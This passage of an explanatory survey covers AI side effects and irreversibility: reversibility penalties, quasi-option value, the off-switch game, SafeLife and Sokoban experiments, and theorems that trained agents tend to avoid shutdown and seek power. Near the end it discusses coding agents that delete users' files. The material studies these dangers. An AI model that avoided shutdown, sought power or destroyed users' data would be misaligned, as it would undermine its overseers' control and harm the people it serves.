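|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
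| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

*Average number of interferences (sushi) or side effects (other rooms) per episode.*

The reversibility reward worked in the vase room, where the agent could reach its goal without doing anything irreversible. With the box and the coins, the agent caused as many side effects under this reward as it did with no auxiliary reward. Only the future-task reward with a baseline avoided both interference and side effects in all the rooms where the researchers could calculate it exactly.

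They could choose β without knowing which side effects to look for. For the exact agents, they tried eight values and kept the highest that still let the agent earn the full task reward. In the earlier tests of relative reachability, the choice of β had depended on a hidden score that counted the side effects.

The exact method ran out of memory with three coins, so only the network could handle that room. It reduced the average number of side effects from 3 to 1.04, which still leaves about one misplaced box per episode. The network also took the sushi in about 5% of episodes, even with the baseline.

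### Which tasks should the agent expect?

A uniform distribution over goal states requires no knowledge of what people want, but under it a particular pattern of shards on the floor is as likely to be a goal as an intact vase. The researchers suggest learning the distribution from human feedback instead. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Krakovna said an impact measure probably can't be useful without taking some account of human values. One way designers can supply that information is through their choice of future tasks.

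A robot that knows what kinds of task to expect can also avoid side effects that are reversible but inconvenient. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot receives three tasks one at a time: move block A to a red area, block B to a blue area, and block C to a green area. An ordinary planner clears block F out of the way by putting it in the blue area, and then has to move it again for the second task. A planner that estimates how much effort likely future tasks will take puts F in a white area instead, which takes slightly more effort at first but leaves the blue area clear for the second task.

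### Quasi-option value

Economists have studied a closely related problem. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered developments that would permanently damage the natural environment at uncertain cost. They concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict such development to some extent. Henry published a similar argument the same year.

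The reason is that a decision-maker who waits may learn something that changes the decision. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains this with two periods. In the first, the decision-maker can preserve an ecosystem or develop it irreversibly. If the ecosystem is still there in the second period, the same choice comes up again, but by then the uncertainty has gone. Quasi-option value is the amount that this information adds to the value of preserving now:

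QOV = E[maxₓ u(x, θ)] − maxₓ E[u(x, θ)].

x is the choice in the second period, θ is whatever was uncertain, and u is the resulting benefit, discounted to the present. The first term assumes the decision-maker learns θ before choosing, while the second assumes a choice based on averages alone. QOV can't be negative, because a decision-maker who learns θ could ignore it.

In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and yields either 4 or 0, with equal probability. Going ahead now is worth 1 on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, going ahead in the second period without learning anything would be worth 0.9. But a decision-maker who learns the outcome first can cancel the project if it would fail, which adds 0.45. This makes waiting worth 1.35, so waiting is better even though the project is worthwhile on average. If the discount factor is below 2/3, going ahead now is better because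 the loss from delay exceeds the value of the information.

The future-task reward has the same structure as the first term. Each Vᵢ\* is the optimal value when the agent knows its task before it starts, so the formula averages the values of the best plans for each task instead of using one plan that does well on average.

We can see the value of information separately by letting the robot in the corridor pause in front of the vase for one step, during which it hears what the second task will be. It then takes the detour if it needs the vase and the shortcut if it doesn't. At γ = 0.9, pausing returns 0.729 + 0.861p. The best course depends on p:

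- below about 9%, break the vase at once
- between about 9% and 53%, wait for the news
- above about 53%, take the detour at once.

If the robot could not pause, it would break the vase whenever p was below 15.4%. When p is between 9% and 15.4%, it leaves the vase alone for now only because it is about to learn more.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, states that quasi-option value gives no reason to delay if delay can't reduce our ignorance. Delay can also cause irreversible losses. Postponing action on global warming avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but allows irreversible warming.

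The practical importance of quasi-option value varies from case to case, and the evidence is limited. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica which found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that this effect mattered much less than ordinary questions of value, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) compare quasi-option value to a tax on development that corrects a decision-maker who ignores future information. The auxiliary reward works similarly. An agent trained on a single task ignores later tasks, so designers reduce its reward when it makes those tasks harder.

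### The agent's uncertainty and the observer's

Turner and colleagues also average over reward functions in their theorems, but the uncertainty can be that of someone observing the agent. They describe the distribution as representing "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". The agent knows its reward function and maximizes it.

The difference matters in the example of the one-way street with five parking spaces, where rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A patient car that knows its rewards leaves space 1 under four fifths of reward functions. An observer who doesn't know the rewards can therefore be 80% confident that the car will leave. The car has no reason to wait for information, because it already knows its rewards.

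Now suppose the car will learn its rewards only after its first move. If it stays in space 1, it can then choose the best of five spaces, for an average reward of 5/6 per step. If it moves on, it can choose from only four, for an average of 4/5. A patient car therefore always stays for the first step.

| When the car learns its rewards | First move |
|---|---|
| Before it moves | Leaves space 1 in 80% of cases |
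| After its first move | Always stays in space 1 |
| Never | Staying and leaving are equally good |

The first two spaces have POWER 5/6 and 4/5. To an observer, these values are averages over many possible cars. A car that knows its rewards has no use for them, but for a car that doesn't yet know its rewards, they are its expected returns. That car has a reason to preserve POWER for one step, until it learns its rewards and, in four cases out of five, drives away. If it will never learn them, every space has the same expected reward of 1/2, so having more spaces to choose from doesn't increase its expected reward.

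An agent can also be uncertain about its own values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that an agent that expects to draw finer distinctions between the things it values should assign positive expected value to doing so, if it might learn something new. For example, a person might value eating out at 4 because it could mean a Thai meal worth 6 or a pizza worth 2. Once they distinguish the two, they can choose the Thai meal. The paper compares this to option value, because the agent can choose the better part of something it previously valued only as an average.

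Uncertainty can make an agent more or less inclined to avoid shutdown, depending on what it is uncertain about. An agent that expects unknown future tasks has a reason to stay on, because it can't do them once it is off. Without a baseline, the future-task reward strengthens that incentive, since it rewards the agent for being able to pursue many goals. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by contrast, a robot is uncertain whether its present plan is what a human wants. It can act at once, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

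Suppose the plan is worth 1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average. If the robot waits and the human always decides correctly, the human stops every bad plan and the average rises to 0.6. The robot has a reason to leave the off-switch working because the human has information the robot lacks. If the human makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 − e, so the robot should act at once if e is above 0.4. A robot that is certain the plan is good gains nothing by waiting, even if the human never makes a mistake.

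## SafeLife, Sokoban and language-model agents

The robots in the corridor and on the one-way street could calculate the value of every option, and the gridworld agents had only a few dozen states to learn about. In a larger task, an agent sees a screen, adjusts a neural network by trial and error, and meets most situations only once. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tested such agents on side effects and irreversible moves in games including SafeLife and Sokoban. These older results come from small networks, but they show what happens to the tendencies described in the theorems when nobody can calculate the optimal policy.

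### A game full of fragile patterns

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) bases its test on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and all update together at each step. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive and otherwise dies.

Some patterns are stable but easy to destroy. In a square block of four living cells, each cell has three living neighbours, so the block lasts forever if nothing disturbs it. If you remove one cell, it grows back at the next step. If you remove two at once, the other two die and nothing replaces them.

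In SafeLife, an agent walks on a grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. Depending on the level, it earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue target area or one point for each red cell it removes. It also earns one point for reaching the exit. Many levels contain green patterns, which have no effect on the reward. Some levels contain spawners, which create yellow cells at random.

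To measure damage, Wainwright and Eckersley compare the green cells after the agent has played with those in a copy of the level where it did nothing. They average each arrangement over 1,000 further time steps because chance can change any single step. The score is the least effort needed to turn one arrangement into the other. A missing cell counts as 1 and moving a cell one square counts as about 0.2, so destroying a block of four cells scores 4, while shifting it by one square scores about 0.8. The agent does not receive this score during training.

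### What agents do without a penalty

Wainwright and Eckersley used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train agents on the task reward alone. PPO is a standard method that repeatedly makes small changes to the policy to favour actions that turned out better than expected.

| Task | Task performance | Damage to green patterns, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 48% | 35% |
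| Remove patterns | 76% | 27% |
| Build patterns near spawners | 48% | 27% |
| Remove patterns near spawners | 76% | 28% |
| Reach the exit | 64% of attempts | 62% |

*Results of agents trained without a side-effect penalty.*

Early in training, damage fell by 30–50% as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, they got better at the task without getting any safer. Wainwright and Eckersley attribute the remaining damage partly to mistakes, but more to the reward, which often gave the agents no reason to be careful. In the exit task, walking through fragile green patterns was easier than walking through yellow ones, which would have grown back. The best policy sometimes avoids disruption, but they call this "far from typical".

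The green patterns play the same role as the vase in the corridor. The agents trained with γ = 0.97, so if reaching the exit were the only source of reward, a ten-step detour to spare the patterns would lower the return by 26%, and sparing them would add no reward.

The same agents did protect patterns that affected their reward. An agent loses points if a pattern it built on a target area collapses. It can hold the pattern together by standing next to it, because an agent freezes the eight cells around itself. With lower discount rates, agents often got stuck in such positions, protecting points they had already earned instead of earning more.

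This contrast should worry anyone who expects option preservation to protect the environment. The agents protected patterns only where their reward depended on them, so better training wouldn't be enough to save the green ones. A more skilful agent would make fewer mistakes but would also be better at finding shortcuts through the green patterns.

### One random auxiliary reward

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), tested whether attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty on changes in what an agent could achieve, could reduce this damage. Their earlier gridworld agents had used auxiliary rewards with a random number for each observation, but no agent could feasibly learn to pursue such rewards in SafeLife, which has billions of states. They generated a simpler one from the screen:

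1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps.
2. A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress each screen into a single number and to reconstruct the screen from it. This number becomes the auxiliary reward.
3. For the next million steps, a second network learns how much auxiliary reward is attainable after each action.
4. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, whose weight λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

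Nobody told the program which patterns mattered.

Turner and colleagues also prove that reversible actions have a limited effect on attainable reward. Suppose the agent can certainly travel from one state to another and back, and the longer of the two journeys takes k steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.97, the limit on the difference is 1 if the return takes one step and 8.8 if it takes ten. If there is no way back, the difference can approach 33.3. An agent can therefore move a crate out of its way for a small penalty if it could easily put the crate back.

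The experiment used four tasks. For each one, the researchers generated four sets of eight levels and trained agents several times on each set.

| Task | AUP's side effects compared with PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |

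They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In levels without spawners, it generally prevented at least as much damage as AUP, but the agents earned less reward. In levels with spawners, the agents wandered and usually earned nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley had found that a similar penalty made agents prefer destroying spawners to letting them create new patterns. As in the example of sushi on a conveyor belt, the penalty also covered changes the agent didn't cause.

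AUP did best on the first task, the only one the researchers used to tune their settings. Its side effects there were 28% of PPO's. When the researchers later tested other settings on new levels of the same kind, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's.

| Setting | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| AUP, λ rising to 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| AUP, λ rising to 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
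| AUP, λ rising to 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| AUP, λ rising to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| AUP, four auxiliary rewards | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| AUP, eight auxiliary rewards | 1.27 | 0.2 |
| No penalty, new level every episode | 5.04 | 32.1 |
| AUP, new level every episode | 3.93 | 26.1 |

*Where the table doesn't state otherwise, AUP used one auxiliary reward, λ rose to 0.1, and agents trained on eight levels.*

The last two rows matter most for using AUP outside the laboratory. In the main experiment, the researchers trained and tested agents on the same levels. When every episode took place in a new level, AUP reduced the side-effect score by only 22%, and the reward fell by 19%. With an encoder that produced 16 numbers instead of one, AUP reduced side effects by a similar amount without the loss of reward.

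Turner and colleagues suspect that one auxiliary reward can be enough because destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve. If so, several auxiliary rewards should work at least as well, but using four or eight nearly stopped the agent from doing its task. The researchers could not explain this. They also could not explain why agents with a penalty sometimes earned more than agents without one, though they suggest the penalty may have helped the agents learn the task.

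The results support the idea that attainable reward can roughly indicate damage in a large environment. They do not show that reward maximization alone preserves options, because the unpenalized agents maximized the same task reward and caused more damage in all four tasks.

### Guessing which screen came first

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) estimated reversibility without auxiliary goals. In a film of the robot in the building with the chute, frames of the landing and the passage can appear in either order, because the robot can walk back and forth. But the basement always comes after the landing. If a program can reliably guess the order of two frames, the change between them is probably hard to undo.

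A program takes two observations from a recorded run, shuffles them, and trains a neural network to predict which came first. The recording shows their order, so nobody has to label actions as reversible or irreversible.

Let φ(s, a) be the probability that an agent following a fixed policy returns to state s after taking action a there. Let ψ(x, y) be the probability that y comes after x when both appear in the same run. The estimated reversibility of the action is

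φ̄(s, a) = E[ψ(s′, s)],

where s′ is the state that follows. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that φ̄ is at least φ/2. An estimate below 0.2 therefore guarantees that the chance of returning is below 0.4. The drop into the basement gets an estimate of 0.

That guarantee covers the policy that produced the recordings, but another policy might make it possible to return. If a robot always walks from the landing to the office and stays there, the order of the two places is completely predictable even though the robot could walk back. The researchers reduce this problem by using agents whose behaviour keeps changing during training and is partly random. They prove that if every action always has a probability of at least ρ, and some sequence of K actions would undo action a, then φ̄ is at least ρᴷ/2.

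This second guarantee quickly becomes too weak to be useful. In one Sokoban example, a push takes at least 17 moves to undo. If an agent chooses among four moves at random, the formula only guarantees an estimate above about 3 in 100 billion. The network has to identify the push as reversible by generalizing from other positions.

A running clock on the screen could also mislead the network. The network could order any two frames from the clock alone, so every action would appear irreversible. As with the unread blog, the result would depend on one small detail in the description of the state.

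### A penalty and a filter

The researchers used the estimate in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when the network is confident about the order of two consecutive observations. Reversibility-aware control (RAC) estimates how reversible an action is before the agent takes it. If the estimate is too low, RAC rejects the action and draws another from the agent's policy.

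RAE therefore penalizes irreversible changes, while RAC tries to block them entirely. A perfectly accurate RAC filter would never let an agent make an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible. RAE scores what happened between two observations regardless of who caused it, so it would penalize an agent when a human ate the sushi.

Turf is a room for testing side effects, where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. It can cross grass, which turns brown permanently, or follow a stone path. Without a penalty, the trained agent showed no preference between the two routes. With RAE, each ruined square reduced its reward by between 0.08 and 0.1, and it learned to keep to the path.

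With RAC, the agent learned to reach the goal without spoiling any grass during training, although it learned more slowly. However, the filter had already been trained on recordings of an agent moving at random, and the network needed examples of spoiled grass to learn that the change was permanent. In a real garden, somebody would first have to ruin some grass or supply recordings from elsewhere.

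The cut-off for rejecting actions also had to be in a narrow range. Below about 0.2 the agent still damaged some grass, and above 0.4 it could not reach the goal. In another room, where wind could push the agent off a cliff, the best cut-off depended on the wind. With a cut-off of 0.1, a randomly moving agent survived to the 250-step limit when there was no wind, but for only 12.5 steps on average when the wind pushed it 40% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 0.4 brought the average back to 250.

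The cliff experiment shows that cautious behaviour can be misleading. The agent moved at random and was not maximizing anything, but the filter made it look as if it wanted to survive.

### Sokoban, where getting stuck costs reward

Grinsztajn and colleagues also tested RAE on full-sized Sokoban puzzles. Each puzzle is a ten-by-ten grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent earns 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the puzzle, and loses 0.1 at every step and 1 for moving a box off a target.

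Unlike the green patterns in SafeLife, the boxes in Sokoban affect the reward. An agent that pushes a box into the wrong corner can't finish the puzzle, so an optimal policy avoids that push without a separate penalty. But an agent has to learn this, and at the start of training it moves almost at random. It often gets stuck, and then learns little about finishing puzzles from the rest of the attempt.

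Before training the agent, the researchers used 100,000 recordings of random play to train the network that guesses the order of observations. The agent performed better with RAE on a set of 1,000 puzzles, consistently solving them all. The network's estimates closely matched the moves' actual reversibility, even though irreversible moves were rare. The researchers attribute the improvement to more efficient exploration.

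A trained agent can therefore take irreversible actions that are suboptimal under its own reward because it has not learned enough. A penalty for irreversible changes can correct this, and in Sokoban it helps the agent earn more of the task reward. In Turf, the same penalty protects something the task reward ignores. An experimenter who saw only that RAE reduced irreversible moves could not tell which effect it had.

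### What training reinforces

Turner and colleagues expected future work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Turner later objected to the focus on optimal policies, in a reply to Matt MacDermott, on the grounds that "reward is not the optimization target".

His argument concerns methods such as PPO, in which each reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to the preceding actions. Those computations might represent the reward itself, but they might equally represent an object, a place or a habit. If an agent receives reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object nearby, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for obtaining reward.

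Suppose the robot on the landing learned to go to the office in a building where only the office had blue walls. Somebody then paints the basement blue and the office white. The optimal policy for the original reward is still to go to the office, but the robot may have learned to look for blue walls, in which case it goes down the chute to the basement.

Proofs that some learning algorithms eventually find an optimal policy generally require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Irreversible actions make this impossible outside a simulator, because an agent that tries everything will soon destroy itself. Turner therefore does not think we can use these proofs to predict what real agents will learn.

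The reply *when is reward ever the optimization target* objects that a simple training method can produce a network that plans. Evolution does not plan, but it produced humans, who can picture the possible moves in a game of Go and try to win. Likewise, PPO might produce a network that chooses actions because it predicts they will bring reward. Turner has since conceded part of this. Language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise from training by itself.

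A trained agent might also come to value something that an optimal agent would only use as a means. In the introduction to his thesis, Turner imagines agents that learn to pursue survival and resources because these went along with success in training. He calls the details implausibly specific. But if a robot learned to stay out of basements because doing so had always led to more reward, it would avoid them even when the best reward was downstairs. It would then value staying out of basements as an end in itself, even though its training reward contained no term for reversibility.

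*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, not that it be optimal. A procedure is retargetable if changing its goals or other settings would redirect it towards different outcomes. The paper applies this idea to agents that learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Predicting what a particular agent will do still requires knowing which settings training is likely to produce.

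### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to supply that missing step in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that the agent learns some reward function, which may differ from the one its designers used. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions that make the agent's actions optimal in the states it visited during training.

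Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. Reward functions for reaching the coin and for reaching the end explain the agent's behaviour equally well, so the set includes both. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. They assume that it can't get back from there to any state it saw in training. Rewards in unfamiliar states have no effect on how well a goal explains the training record, so rearranging them produces another goal in the set. The proof then has three steps:

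- Suppose shutting down is optimal, and let x be some state that the agent could reach and revisit.
- If the agent is patient enough, its discounted visits to x count for more than the single visit to the shutdown state. Shutdown can then be optimal only if its reward is higher than x's.
- Swapping the two rewards makes avoiding shutdown better.

If there are n such states, each goal for which shutdown is optimal has at least n counterparts for which avoiding it is optimal. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set, or 90% if n is 9.

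Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax, including that rewards are never negative. That assumption matters a lot because the shutdown state gives its reward only once. If the agent's only alternative is a state where it can stay forever, and γ is 0.9, staying there is worth ten times the reward of a single visit.

| Range of rewards | Shutdown gives its reward once | Shutdown gives its reward at every step |
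|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5% | 50% |
| −1 to 0 | 95% | 50% |

*Share of reward functions for which shutdown is optimal, with rewards drawn uniformly.*

If every state has a negative reward, the optimal policy for most goals is to shut down as soon as possible. Grinsztajn and colleagues noticed a similar risk when they trained a pole-balancing agent with only penalties for irreversible changes. If the penalties were too frequent, the agent could learn to end the episode quickly instead of keeping the pole up.

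The result also assumes that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the set. Thorstad's objection to counting rearranged values applies here too. Training may strongly favour some goals that fit the record over others, and a proof about the size of the set can't show which. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also warns that such results may have limited use for predicting what future agents will do. It argues that the results are more likely to be predictive if agents have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

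Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem does not imply that agents will preserve the green patterns in SafeLife. The agents destroyed many of these patterns during training, and a goal belongs to the training-compatible set only if it makes those actions optimal. This excludes goals for which the agents would have taken a detour to protect those patterns. Training can therefore leave an agent with a reason to avoid shutdown but no reason to preserve its surroundings.

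### Language models with access to files

Language-model agents can delete files, overwrite databases and change settings on real computers. Their training makes their behaviour harder to interpret. They first learn from human writing, which includes much advice about backups, and developers can also train them directly to ask before deleting anything. If such an agent doesn't delete a file, it might need the file for its task, or it might have learned to be careful with files in general.

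*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for harm caused by coding agents, which are language models that write and run code. It includes harmless requests that leave some details unclear, and one criterion is that an ordinary user could plausibly make the request. For example, a user might ask an agent to "prepare the directory for a clean run", and an unsafe agent might read this too broadly and delete files the user wanted to keep. The criterion excludes a request to delete every file in the directory, including files the script didn't create, because that explicitly asks for the damage.

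The user's request, like the instruction to cross the corridor, doesn't list everything that should stay the same, so an agent may empty the directory because it interprets the task as requiring that.

Counting deleted files would show how often agents cause damage, but not why they spare the other files. An experimenter could investigate why by varying whether the agent needs a file while keeping the file equally valuable to the user.

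| File without a backup | An agent that cares only about the task | An agent trained to be cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Needed later in the task | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Not needed for the task | Has no reason to keep it | Keeps it |

If agents spared the files they needed but deleted others whenever that saved a step, their restraint would look instrumental. Trained caution would be a better explanation if they spared both kinds equally often.

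The second result would still leave one instrumental explanation. An agent might expect the user to ask for something else later, and so keep a file it doesn't need for its present task, like the robot that saves the vase for flowers. The experimenter could test this by telling some agents that they will receive no further tasks but that the user still needs the file.
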